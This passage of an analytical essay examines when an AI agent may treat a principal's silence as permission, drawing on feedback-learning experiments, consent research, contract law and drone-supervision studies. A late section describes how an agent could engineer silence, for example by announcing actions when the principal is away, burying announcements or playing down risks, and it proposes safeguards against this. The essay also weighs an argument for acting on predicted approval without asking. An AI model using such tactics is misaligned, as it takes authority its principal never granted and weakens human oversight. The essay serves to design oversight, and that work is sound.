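The first of their two algorithms, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), tracks the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants in a given situation. It performs the most likely action, then multiplies each action's probability by the chance of the trainer's response, including silence, if that action were the one wanted. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The developer must set μ+ and μ− in advance. If the two are equal, silence leaves the probabilities unchanged.

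The second algorithm, inferring-SABL or I-SABL, works out the trainer's habits during training. Rewards and punishments show it the right action in some situations. It can then check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right or wrong actions, and use the answer in situations where the trainer has said little. It scores each action as

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences).

Here α is a positive weight, and β is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for silence, averaged over all possible values of μ+ and μ−, with the most weight on the values that best explain the training so far. β is positive for a trainer who mostly punishes and negative for one who mostly rewards.

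Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with volunteers, who trained an animated dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The volunteer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the correct response to every rat in 53% of sessions. The comparison agents, which treated feedback as a score of +1 or −1, did so in 17% of sessions if they ignored silence and 19% if they counted it as zero. SABL's advantage came from treating feedback as evidence of the right action. It assumed equal values of μ+ and μ− and so ignored silence too, which means this result isn't evidence for interpreting silence.

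The second study did test the interpretation of silence. I-SABL learned every response in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed significantly fewer steps. Both learned the first three quarters of the responses at about the same speed, probably because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer a strategy. Only 26 people completed this study, and most had experience with dogs.

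Across both studies, the volunteers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 training sessions, mostly punished in 6, did both in 93 and rarely did either in 3. The pattern depends on who is training. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were not recruited for an interest in dogs, did both in 86% of sessions and mostly rewarded in 11%. Whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

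Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers to measure the effect of a wrong assumption. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed.

| Treatment of silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct strategy known in advance | 65 | 51 |
| Strategy inferred during training | 69 | 76 |
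| Silence ignored | 153 | 191 |
| Opposite strategy assumed | Usually never learned | Usually never learned |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, but assuming it meant the opposite of what the trainer intended usually made learning impossible, because the agent took each uncorrected mistake as confirmation. An agent that knows nothing about its principal's habits should therefore leave its estimate of the principal's wishes unchanged after a silence until it has some evidence of what silence means.

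A principal's habits can also change. In the first volunteer study, people switched from mostly rewarding to balanced feedback in about 7% of sessions. One participant described ignoring mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had "learned". Silence after a mistake from that participant was normal early on and unusual later. Neither algorithm allows for such a change.

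A contract assistant can learn a principal's habits as I-SABL does, from earlier questions that the principal eventually answered. Suppose the principal said yes 12 times, 6 of them within two hours, and no 8 times, 7 of them within two hours. With u still at 0.2, two hours of silence has a ratio of 2 and raises the estimate to 0.82. If two of the 8 noes had come late instead of one, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate 0.78, so a short log leaves a lot of uncertainty. The log also has to distinguish timeouts from answers, since some software reports a timeout as a choice by the user.

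### Doing nothing as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts many ways of inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour into one framework. The robot treats the behaviour as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, and works out what each option would lead it to do. A person watching a robot with an off switch can press the switch or do nothing. Doing nothing lets the robot finish its plan, so it is evidence that the person prefers this to stopping the robot.

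Suppose the assistant announces that it is about to renew the contract. The principal behaves like the fallible human in the off-switch game, who wrongly stops a good renewal about 12% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one about 2% of the time. If the principal is certain to see the announcement, silence is 49 times as likely from an approver as from an objector, and the assistant's estimate that the principal approves rises to 99%. A 20% chance that the principal never sees it lowers the ratio to 4.2 and the estimate to 91%. Jeon and colleagues' options for the off switch don't include the possibility that the person isn't watching, so a developer would have to add it.

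When people can respond in several ways, the response they choose is further evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues call this choice meta-choice. In their simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off as it crossed a grid containing a goal and some lava. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so a robot that took the unused corrections into account could infer from a shutdown that the lava was very bad. In another, the person corrected the path when they could have switched the robot off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered. The robot that used this evidence made better choices in new layouts, and its advantage grew as the person chose between the two responses more rationally.

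The extra inference did harm when the simulated person picked between the two types of feedback at random, because the robot drew strong conclusions from a meaningless choice. If the person was at least moderately rational, a wrong guess about how rational they were made little difference to the robot's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues also note that people may avoid a type of feedback because it takes effort. A principal who could have sent "not yet" with one tap, and didn't, has probably not seen the question. If answering required writing a paragraph, the principal may have put it off.

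Other researchers have studied people who were certainly present. *Bsmooth* (2016) describes a system that offers a default meaning for an ambiguous search term and learns from whether people keep it. Some people may keep the default out of laziness, so the study compared acceptance with explicit answers. The rates were close, with a "lazy abandonment gap" of about 5%, but varied considerably from term to term. The gap appeared with both good and bad defaults.

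*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model judge whether a user's latest message is positive or negative feedback on its previous action. The instructions count simply moving on to the next stage as positive. This is more reasonable than counting silence as positive, since a user who moves on is at least paying attention. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) distinguishes the feedback implied by silence from reactions such as facial expressions and tone of voice. An agent that asks by message usually can't observe such reactions, so it has only the silence to interpret.

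### Parents who did not return the form

Research in schools provides direct evidence of what silent people want. Some studies include a child only if a parent returns a signed form (active consent), while others include the child unless a parent refuses (passive consent). Many parents don't reply under either system, and researchers have sometimes followed up with them.

*An Assessment of Active Versus Passive Methods for Obtaining Parental Consent* (Ellickson and Hawes, 1989) studied two junior high schools. First-class mail got the forms to almost all parents, but the researchers often needed other methods to get their attention. Parents who didn't respond to a passive request had typically made a conscious decision to approve. Those who didn't respond to an active request generally had no objection either and had not deliberately refused.

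*Characteristics of Responding-, Nonresponding- and Refusing-Parents in an Adolescent Lifestyle Choice Study* (Baker, Yardley and McCaul, 2001) compared parents who had been asked for active consent. Those who didn't answer were more likely to have jobs than those who consented, but the two groups had similar attitudes to research on adolescents. Parents who refused had different attitudes. This is weaker evidence of what the silent parents wanted than asking them would be, because a parent can favour research in general and still object to a particular study.

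These findings show that most silent parents approved, but they don't show that silence was evidence of approval. Parents usually consent to school studies. In one study by RAND, a research organisation, 8.5% of parents refused under passive consent. When approval is this common, most silent parents will approve even if objectors are much more likely to be silent than parents who approve.

An experiment with vaccination forms lets us estimate the ratio. *A cluster randomised feasibility study of an adolescent incentive intervention* offered girls in some schools an incentive to return a consent form for HPV vaccination. These schools got back 87% of the forms, compared with 67% in the other schools, and 76% of their girls had consent, compared with 61%. If the two groups of families were otherwise alike, and the incentive changed nobody's mind, then 20% of all families answered only because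 of the incentive. About three quarters of those answers were yes, compared with about 91% of the answers given without an incentive.

On these figures, about 20% of approving families and 45% of objecting ones needed the incentive to answer. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore about 0.43, so silence was evidence against consent even though most silent families approved. The same ratio would lower the contract assistant's estimate from 70% to about 50%, and it should refrain. The ratio is rough because it leaves out the 13% of families who didn't answer even with an incentive, and because return rates differed widely between schools.

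Approval isn't always the usual answer. Nakkash, Al Mulla and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges to obtaining parental permission for child participation*, sent forms to 4,314 parents in Qatar for a programme to prevent waterpipe smoking. Of the 2,308 who answered, 840 agreed and 1,468 refused. Researchers would have had little basis for assuming that the other 2,006 approved. The most common reason for refusing, given by about a quarter of those who explained their decision, was bad timing, such as a clash with exams. Some of these parents might have agreed to the same programme a month later.

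Many forms go missing before a parent makes a decision. *Mid-Adolescent Predictors of Adult Drinking Levels in Early Adulthood and Gender Differences*, an Australian study, got back between 45% and 70% of its forms on the required days, depending on the school. Students and teachers said the rest were missing almost entirely because students forgot to take them home, show them to their parents or bring them back. If they were right, u was very large and silence was almost no evidence of the parents' wishes. But the students and teachers may not have known about parents who saw the form and ignored it.

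The wording of the request determines who has to reply. Under passive consent, an objecting parent has to reply and an approving one doesn't, so silence should be evidence of approval. Under active consent, an objecting parent can refuse by not replying. The contract assistant's messages can differ in the same way, as with "I will renew at five unless you object" and "I will let the contract lapse unless you confirm". The assistant needs separate estimates of a and b for these two messages, because past answers to one predict answers to the other poorly.

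Whether researchers treat silence as consent can determine whether most people are included in a study. *Parental Consent Procedures* reports that a school alcohol programme recruited 91.8% of students under passive consent, which counts silence as a yes, and 30.4% under active consent, which requires a reply. The students recruited through active consent also drank less and had fewer problems from drinking, so the families who answered an active request were not typical. An agent that learns its principals' preferences only from those who reply could similarly mistake the preferences of an unusual group for those of all its principals.

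### Making silence more informative

A read receipt changes the estimate of approval as well as the expected wait. In the first contract example, a receipt showing that the principal had opened the message would reduce u to zero and raise the estimate from 0.83 to 0.92. If the assistant could see that the message was still unopened, the estimate would return to 0.70. The assistant should renew the contract in both cases.

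With the speeds reversed, the receipt could change the default. The estimate would be 0.32 if the message had been opened, so the assistant should refrain, and 0.70 if it hadn't, so the assistant should renew. There is a 53% chance that a silent principal hasn't seen the question, in which case renewing is worth 1, so checking the receipt would be worth about 0.5. In practice a receipt is weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone opened the message, perhaps while doing something else.

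An agent can also make refusing easier, for example with a button that sends a no without asking for an explanation. If the button raised the probability that objectors who saw the question would answer from 0.9 to 0.98, silence would raise the estimate to 0.87 instead of 0.83. Even if every objector who saw the question answered, the estimate in this example would rise only to 0.875 unless more principals also saw the message.

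If approving is just as easy, and approvers also answer with probability 0.98, the assistant can no longer infer anything about the principal's wishes from silence. But nearly everyone who sees the question now answers it, and there is a 93% chance that a silent principal hasn't seen it. Schools have also encouraged both answers. Guidance from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction describes a cover sheet promising the child's class a donation for each form returned, "whether you check yes or no".

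With a second channel, fewer principals miss the question. If email and text messages fail independently, each 20% of the time, only 4% of principals miss both. The limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 25, and the estimate after silence rises to 0.90 with the original reply probabilities. The benefit is much smaller if the same cause blocks both channels, as when the principal is on a long flight.

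Dent, Sussman and Stacy (1997), in *The Impact of a Written Parental Consent Policy On Estimates*, found that calling parents at home substantially increased the response to a school drug survey. Adding the students whose parents consented by phone also made the sample more representative. *Opt-out rates and reasons for non-participation in a single-arm feasibility trial (ENGAGE)* describes a similar procedure for parents of children treated for cancer. If a parent hadn't answered a postal invitation within four weeks, the researchers called up to five times over the next four weeks. They called to check that the invitation had arrived and to let the parent ask questions or opt out of the study and any further contact.

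A developer can also find out what silent principals wanted by asking them later. Berry, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *A randomised controlled trial to compare opt-in and opt-out parental consent*, planned this for a study of vaccine safety. They randomly assigned mothers to return a form either to take part or to stay out, then phoned households to ask why they had or hadn't returned it. After taking a default, the contract assistant could ask whether the principal had seen the question and what they would have answered. It should ask soon, before the principal forgets. When Nakkash and colleagues interviewed 28 parents about five months after sending out the forms, 8 didn't remember what they had decided.

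## When silence counts as permission

Suppose the contract assistant is 99% sure that its principal wants the renewal. A reply is then worth only 0.2, so there is almost no reason to ask. But if the company allows only the principal to commit the company to a contract, the assistant has no authority to sign the renewal, even if it is right that the principal wants it.

*Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the English Court of Common Pleas in 1862, involved a correct prediction of this kind. Paul Felthouse, a London builder, wanted to buy his nephew's horse. He thought they had agreed on £30, but the nephew thought the price was 30 guineas, or £31 10s. The uncle offered to split the difference and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". The nephew didn't reply, but he was content with the price. When he auctioned his farm stock, he told the auctioneer, Bindley, that the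 horse was already sold. Bindley forgot and sold it for £33.

The uncle sued Bindley and lost. The judges accepted that the nephew "in his own mind intended" his uncle to have the horse. But the nephew had not told his uncle or done anything else to bind himself, so the horse never became the uncle's.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, A. John Simmons (1979) defines consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only you are free to act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere. Consent must be intentional, voluntary and expressed in some way. Simmons distinguishes it from behaviour that shows only that a person would have agreed if asked. A principal's year of praise for the supplier is good evidence for the assistant's 99% confidence that the principal would agree, but it doesn't give the assistant a right to sign.

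### The case for acting on predicted approval

On the opposing view, permission matters because it protects the principal's interests, so if an agent already knows the answer, waiting for a "yes" protects nothing and wastes time. Renewing the 99% contract at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, while asking and waiting two hours is worth 9.9 − 2 = 7.9. Over 200 such contracts, an assistant that always asked would do 360 worse than one that renewed at once, even after counting the two unwanted renewals it would prevent.

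People accept this reasoning in emergencies, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. German law extends it to ordinary business. Under the Civil Code, someone who looks after another person's affairs without a mandate can recover their expenses if they acted in line with that person's interest and actual or presumed wishes. But they must notify the person as soon as they can and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous.

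The calculation for the 200 contracts also depends on the 99% being accurate. If the assistant's predictions were right only 80% of the time, renewing at once would be worth 4 and asking would be worth 6, so not asking would lose 2 per contract. The principal can't easily tell whether the assistant is right 99% or 80% of the time, because an assistant that never asks produces few answers to check its predictions against.

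An agent can also predict the wrong thing. The principal may want the renewal but be withholding the signature to bargain for a discount, or because a business partner expects to be consulted. A defender of predicted approval can reply that the agent should estimate how likely the principal is to approve of its acting without asking. This estimate is better and will often be lower, but it still leaves out what Simmons considers the main purpose of consent, which is to protect a person's freedom to choose whether to be bound, even to an arrangement that would serve them well.

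Later approval doesn't always fix the problem either. Two days after the auction, the nephew wrote a letter that treated the horse as his uncle's. The Court of Common Pleas held that even if this letter confirmed an earlier spoken bargain, it could not retroactively bind the auctioneer, who had already sold the horse.

Asking about every action the assistant is nearly certain its principal would approve is wasteful, but the principal can prevent this by giving permission in advance. They might tell the assistant to renew any contract under $5,000 if it is at least 95% sure they would want the renewal. The assistant then uses its prediction to decide when to exercise authority the principal has expressly given. The principal has chosen the threshold and accepted the risk of mistakes, and can withdraw the permission if the predictions prove unreliable.

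### What a message needs before silence can be consent

Silence can count as consent. In Simmons's example, a chairman tells a board meeting that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if there are any objections. When nobody speaks, the members have consented to the change as fully as if they had shouted "aye", and they are obliged to come on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for treating silence as consent.

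Silence counts as consent only if the person knows what is happening and it is clear that the situation calls for their consent. An agent's message often fails to meet these conditions. In the earlier example of an announced renewal, the principal had a 20% chance of missing the announcement, and silence raised the assistant's estimate of approval to 91%. But about 29% of the silences come from principals who never saw the announcement. Although most of these principals would have approved, none of them consented. An agent can address this by starting the objection period only after the principal acknowledges the message.

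The person must also have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and must know how to do so. "I'm planning to renew soon, shout if that's a problem" gives no definite period. A 60-second window is definite, but it is reasonable only if the person is looking at the screen and the choice is simple.

Simmons's third condition is that the person knows when the period for objecting ends. "By the end of the day" is unclear if the agent's server and the principal are in different time zones. To meet the conditions so far, the assistant might write that it will renew the contract for 12 months at 5 p.m. on Thursday, London time, unless the principal presses a button marked "No".

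Silence counts as permission only if objecting is reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by turning a perfect back handspring. An agent can create a similar obstacle by writing from an address that doesn't accept replies, or by requiring a written explanation for any objection. In *Day v. Caton*, a dispute over whether a silent landowner had to pay for a neighbour's wall, an American court said that silence might not show consent if the owner could object only "at the expense of much time and trouble".

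Finally, objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences for the person. If the chairman were also the local magistrate and imprisoned anyone who disagreed with him, the board's silence would not count as permission. Being nervous about speaking to him, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, would not break the condition. An agent would break it by announcing that it would abandon a project the principal depended on if the answer was "no". Simmons admits that this condition is more controversial than the others. One could say instead that a frightened person consents but that the consent isn't binding, in which case the agent would still have no permission.

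A principal who dismisses the message as junk may technically meet all five conditions. This silence still isn't consent under the philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*. Raz requires the person to believe that their act or omission will change what somebody else may or must do, and to act or refrain because of that belief. An agent can't observe this belief, so it can only write and deliver its message in a way that makes a silent principal very likely to have it.

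Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defends a different definition for politics, in which tacit consent is the absence of active dissent. A citizen has years to dissent and many ways to do it. But an agent that applied this definition to a single message would count a principal on a long flight as consenting.

These conditions separate a timeout from a veto window, although the two can look identical in software. A timeout is chosen to limit the loss from waiting, and the best one for the contract was about 4.2 hours when some messages went unseen. That is not a reasonable period for objecting if the principal spends the whole afternoon in surgery. The assistant may be right to stop waiting at that point, but it can still do only what it already had permission to do.

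### What the law treats as acceptance

In contract disputes, courts have often had to decide whether one person may treat another's silence as a yes, and they have generally said no. Article 18 of the UN convention on international sales, reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, states that silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance". Contract law deals mostly with offers between two parties, though, whereas an assistant is asking its own principal for authority.

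JD Supra reports a case in which a customer bought a Samsung phone and left the shop without the box, which held a 101-page brochure with a clause sending disputes to arbitration. When he sued, Samsung argued that he had accepted the clause by not objecting, and the courts disagreed. The Ninth Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California, repeated the general rule that silence is not acceptance in another case about a Samsung phone. An agent that puts its proposed renewal on page 40 of a weekly report and treats silence as approval is in much the same position as Samsung.

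Section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the exceptions. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) explains them, and a jury instruction from the New Mexico Supreme Court (1991) follows them closely.

Silence can count as acceptance when someone uses services they could have refused, knowing the provider expected payment. If a principal watches an assistant run a paid database search every morning and uses the results, they can't easily complain about the bill. This rule wouldn't cover a search they didn't know about.

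Silence can also be acceptance when the offer invites acceptance by silence and the silent person intends to accept. Both conditions are necessary. *Felthouse v Bindley* might have ended differently under this exception if the nephew had been the one in court, since the uncle had invited silence and the nephew meant to accept. Keating, one of the judges, said there would "probably have been some difficulty" in a dispute between the two of them. The exception is of little help to an agent deciding whether to act, because the agent can't see what the principal intends. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, notes that silence remains ambiguous even when the offer says that it will count as assent.

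The last exception applies when previous dealings make it reasonable to expect people to say so if they don't want to accept. The court in *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (published by Chicago-Kent College of Law) applied similar reasoning to a seller that took an order for meal and then said nothing. The seller's salesman could have told the buyer on any of his weekly visits that it was rejecting the order. The court decided that the seller had taken unreasonably long to respond and treated its silence as acceptance. Likewise, a principal who has agreed to let an assistant announce routine renewals, and has watched it do so for a year, is expected to speak up if they don't want the next one. A renewal at ten times the usual price would fall outside that practice.

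The rules for personal data are stricter. Under Recital 32 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent should be given by a "clear affirmative act", and silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity should not count. Mondaq's *Pre-Checked Boxes Do Not Constitute Valid Consent Under GDPR* describes how the EU's highest court applied this to a website promotion with a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies, small files that track visitors. The court held that users had to consent actively.

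Other GDPR recitals resemble Simmons's conditions but are stricter. Consent is not free if the person can't refuse "without detriment", whereas Simmons excludes only extreme consequences. Whoever relies on consent should also be able to show that the person gave it. Under these rules, an assistant booking a trip can't announce that it will send a colleague's medical needs to the hotel at noon unless the colleague objects. The GDPR allows some uses of data on other grounds, such as carrying out a contract with the person, but silence isn't the justification in those cases either.

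### Officials who miss a deadline

Some laws treat an authority's silence as approval. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business generally has its authorisation if the authority doesn't decide on its application within a fixed period. The period starts only when the application is complete. The authority must acknowledge the application and, where the rule applies, state in the acknowledgement that silence will count as approval. Governments can make exceptions to protect the public interest, including the interests of third parties. California has a similar rule for building projects, but a missed deadline counts as approval only if the public has received the required notice.

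Under these rules, silence counts as permission even if an official was about to refuse when the deadline passed. The legislature has decided that endless waiting is worse than an occasional bad permit, and it has given the authority a duty to answer and warned it what happens if it doesn't. An agent can't create such a duty by sending a message, but a company could, for example by making its managers responsible for answering purchasing questions within a working day and telling them that small orders will otherwise go ahead.

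Unlike the uncle in his letter, the applicant in these cases doesn't write the rule that treats silence as consent. The Court of Common Pleas said the uncle had no right to impose a sale on his nephew just because the nephew hadn't written to refuse.

### Organisations that choose a veto window

Diplomats often make decisions by treating silence as consent. In a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted if no member objects in time. When the pandemic prevented the UN General Assembly from meeting in March 2020, the Assembly allowed its president to circulate draft decisions this way, with at least 72 hours for objections. NATO has long used a similar procedure.

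Silence is a reasonable basis for these decisions because members have accepted the procedure beforehand and employ people to read what the chair sends. An objection doesn't need a majority and usually sends the text back for more negotiation. The procedure is weakest for a small delegation that receives several texts at once and can't get instructions from its capital in time, because its silence may mean only that it is overworked.

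Open-source software projects have an informal version called lazy consensus. In Apache Software Foundation projects, a contributor can announce a change and make it if nobody objects within a stated period, commonly 72 hours. The volunteers live in different time zones and have other jobs, so a shorter period would exclude many of them. The project keeps every earlier version of its code, so someone who missed the deadline can still ask for the change to be removed. Apache expects anyone who vetoes a code change to give a technical reason, which makes objecting harder than Simmons might like but discourages frivolous vetoes.

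The contract assistant can't copy the 72-hour veto window, because waiting that long would lose 72 units on a decision where a reply is worth 6. Long veto windows suit decisions that can wait. When waiting causes large losses, the principal and the agent need to agree on the agent's authority before the question arises.

### Approval-required and veto-window automation

Engineers have studied the same choice since the 1970s. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, which they call management by exception.

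The two levels differ in whether the assistant acts when the principal doesn't reply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the principal sees the contract question within two hours and answers correctly, and that the assistant decides when the two hours are up. If it renews only on a yes, the expected value is 0.8 × 7 − 2 = 3.6. If it renews unless it hears a no, it also renews in the 20% of cases where nobody saw the question. Renewing in those cases is worth 1 on average, which raises the expected value to 3.8.

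The two rules have similar averages but make different mistakes. The approval rule misses a wanted renewal 14% of the time, and the veto window produces an unwanted one 6% of the time. In general, the veto window's advantage equals the chance of no answer times the expected value of acting without one. If an unwanted renewal lost 30 instead of 20, acting without an answer would have an expected value of −2, and the veto window would be worse by 0.4.

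This comparison assumes that people are as careful when they can veto an action as when they have to approve it. The veto window loses its advantage if, for more than about 4% of the unwanted renewals they see, principals let the renewal pass but would have refused it if asked.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, looked for this kind of carelessness in a simulation of military drones. Twelve people each supervised four drones with orders to destroy a list of targets. They worked in four groups of three, each with a different level of automation. The first group had a table of information, the second a graphical timeline, and the third a timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

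During each half-hour session, commanders sometimes sent a text message removing a target from the list, and the operator had to notice it and make sure the drone didn't fire. Operators destroyed one wrong target in the sessions with 7 unexpected events and seven wrong targets in the sessions with 13. Operators with the veto window made more of these errors than those with either version of the timeline, even though they scored best on questions about what was happening. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that they had become complacent and were letting the computer fire without checking the latest orders. They conclude that veto windows may be unsuitable where a wrong action is very harmful, and more appropriate for tasks such as reconnaissance.

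The evidence for complacency is weak. Operators made only eight errors in all, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The group with only the table of information also made more errors than the two timeline groups, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain those errors because its operators fired every weapon themselves. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on what appears to be the same experiment, found that the veto window gave the best performance on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets.

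The experiment also didn't include a group at level 5. The closest was the third group, whose computer made suggestions. That group had the lowest overall scores in the busy sessions, but Cummings and Mitchell attribute this mainly to the display, which led operators to keep asking for more time to reach their targets, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of requiring approval. They also summarise two earlier drone studies by Ruff and colleagues, which tested approval before action. In the first, operators who had to approve each action performed best and understood the situation best. In the second, the levels of automation made no difference.

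A veto window therefore seems most defensible when a missed objection would do little damage. The experiments don't reliably show how many objections people will miss, but a developer can measure this by occasionally announcing a harmless action that the principal should obviously reject, provided the principal has agreed to such tests.

### Who chooses the hour, the window and the default

In the drone experiment, the researchers fixed the window at 30 seconds. An office agent may be able to choose when to send its message, how long the window lasts and what happens when it closes, which would let it make silence almost certain.

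Suppose the principal objects to the renewal, answers messages at a rate of one per hour while at work, and goes home at five. If the assistant sends its message at ten in the morning and waits four hours, there is a 98% chance that the objection arrives in time. With the same message and the same four-hour window, the chance is 86% if the assistant starts at three in the afternoon and zero if it starts at five. An assistant that uses the principal's calendar to decide how long to wait can also use it to find times when no objection will arrive.

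If developers reward an agent for completing tasks, and it completes more of them when it sends its announcements in the evening, training will favour evening announcements even if the agent isn't scheming. The agent could also send so many announcements that the principal stops reading them, or describe a large change in reassuring terms. The timing, number and wording of announcements each need a separate safeguard, set by the principal or the developer.

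| What the agent chooses | How it can produce silence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | Announces the action when the principal is away | Count only the principal's working hours, starting when they acknowledge the message |
| Length of the window | Allows too little time to read and think | Set a minimum for each type of action, which the agent can lengthen but not shorten |
| Default | Makes its own preferred action the result of silence | List the actions that may follow silence, and require a yes for all others |
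| Number of announcements | Buries an important one among trivial ones | Limit how many windows can be open at once |
| Wording | Hides the price or plays down the risk | Show the action, amount and deadline in a fixed format that the software fills in |
| Way of objecting | Asks for reasons or a long form | Provide "No" and "Not yet" buttons that need no explanation |

The software, rather than the model, should enforce these limits and track the time. It should also record when the principal opened each message and when the agent acted, so that someone can later check whether the principal had a fair chance to object. If most of an agent's unopposed actions followed windows that opened on Friday afternoon, its principal has a reason to resume requiring approval.

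An agent may reasonably suggest a change to the rules, such as a shorter reply window for small orders, but it needs an explicit yes before adopting the change. If silence were enough, an agent could announce late on a Friday, when people are unlikely to reply, that it would treat silence as permission from then on.

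## Choosing what happens if no reply comes

The rules about permission limit an agent's defaults but usually leave several. The contract assistant has so far had two, renewing the contract and letting it lapse. Suppose the supplier also offers, for an extra 2, a renewal that the principal can cancel at any time. It is worth 8 if the principal wants to renew and −2 if not, so its expected value is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5, compared with 1 for an ordinary renewal.

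A reply before signing would still be useful, because the assistant could then choose between an ordinary renewal and no contract, for an expected value of 7. That is 2 more than the new default, whereas it was 6 more than the old one. For the earlier principal with an unknown reply rate, the timeout was 2v − 4 hours, where v is the value of a reply. Reducing v from 6 to 2 cuts the timeout from eight hours to zero, so the assistant should take the cancellable renewal immediately and let the principal answer later.

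The supplier might also agree to continue on the old terms until the principal answers, for a one-time fee of 3. This would put the assistant in a safe state, where further waiting does little or no harm. Or the assistant could ask a deputy who has the authority to decide, takes half an hour and is right 90% of the time. The table compares all five defaults for the same principal.

| Default | Value without waiting for the principal | Value of a reply | Best timeout | Value with that timeout |
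|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the contract lapse | 0 | 7 | 10 hours | 3.57 |
| Renew outright | 1 | 6 | 8 hours | 3.67 |
| Pay to keep the old terms | 4 | 3 | 2 hours | 4.33 |
| Renew with a right to cancel | 5 | 2 | None: act at once | 5 |
| Ask the deputy | 5.2 | 1.8 | None: ask at once | 5.2 |

The worse the default, the longer the assistant should wait before taking it. Waiting also makes the choice between two poor defaults less important. Renewing outright is worth 1 more than letting the contract lapse, but the difference shrinks to 0.1 if the assistant asks first, because the principal usually answers before the timeout. The two defaults still lead to different mistakes. Renewing by default ends in an unwanted renewal about 3% of the time, and letting the contract lapse by default ends in a missed renewal about 6% of the time.

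The right to cancel is useful only if the principal uses it. If the principal would cancel an unwanted renewal in time with probability q, the cancellable renewal is worth 6q − 1. A 20% chance that the principal never sees the message lowers its value from 5 to 3.8. If q is below one third, the assistant should renew outright instead of paying for a right that will probably go unused. If the right to cancel expires after a month, the assistant needs a second default in case the principal still hasn't answered by then.

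### When refraining does harm

Not acting is usually the cautious choice when the action is sending an email or deleting a file, but some losses happen because nobody acts. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a NATO workshop, describes agents that would respond to malware much faster than a person could, before it caused major damage or destroyed the agents themselves. Agents on vehicles or carried by soldiers would also sometimes lose their communications link. If such an agent did nothing whenever it couldn't reach a person, an attacker could stop it from responding just by cutting the link.

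For systems that can kill, Kott and colleagues suggest leaving the final decision to a person, or physically separating the weapons so that even a rogue agent can't reach them. When no reply comes, the same agent might therefore need to act against malware but refrain from firing a weapon, so a single default wouldn't suit both cases.

A safe state helps by reducing the harm caused by waiting. If waiting causes no harm, any chance of a reply justifies it. But a state may be safe only for a short time. A half-finished database update might harm nobody at first and then block every customer's order the next morning.

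### Keeping choices open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Developed land can't easily become wild again, but an owner who waits can still develop the land next year, when more is known about its value. All three showed that a planner who treats uncertain benefits as if they were certain to equal their averages will develop too readily. Arrow and Fisher called the value that this planner overlooks quasi-option value.

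Suppose the supplier's offer stays open until tomorrow, waiting does no harm, and the principal will certainly have answered by then. Waiting is worth 7, because the assistant will know the answer when it decides. If it used only today's averages, it would value renewing at 1 on either day and see no reason to wait. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value, which is also the value of a reply. An assistant that has already included the reply in its calculation has counted this value, so it shouldn't add a bonus for keeping its options open.

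An expected-value calculation undervalues waiting when it omits something the agent could learn, whether from the principal's reply or from another source. Suppose the principal is unreachable, but in an hour the supplier will publish a price list that would let the assistant recognize a third of the unwanted renewals as mistakes. Waiting for the list would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the delay would lose 1. The assistant should therefore wait the hour, even though no reply will come.

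These arguments favour whichever action keeps more choices open, which isn't always inaction. If the supplier will give the assistant's place to another customer at noon, letting the contract lapse is irreversible, while the cancellable renewal keeps both outcomes possible. In ordinary work, agents can often keep choices open by archiving files instead of deleting them, saving an email as a draft, or reserving a refundable hotel room. But an archived file can be recovered only while the archive exists, and a refundable booking may still use up somebody's credit limit.

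### Mistakes that nobody can repair

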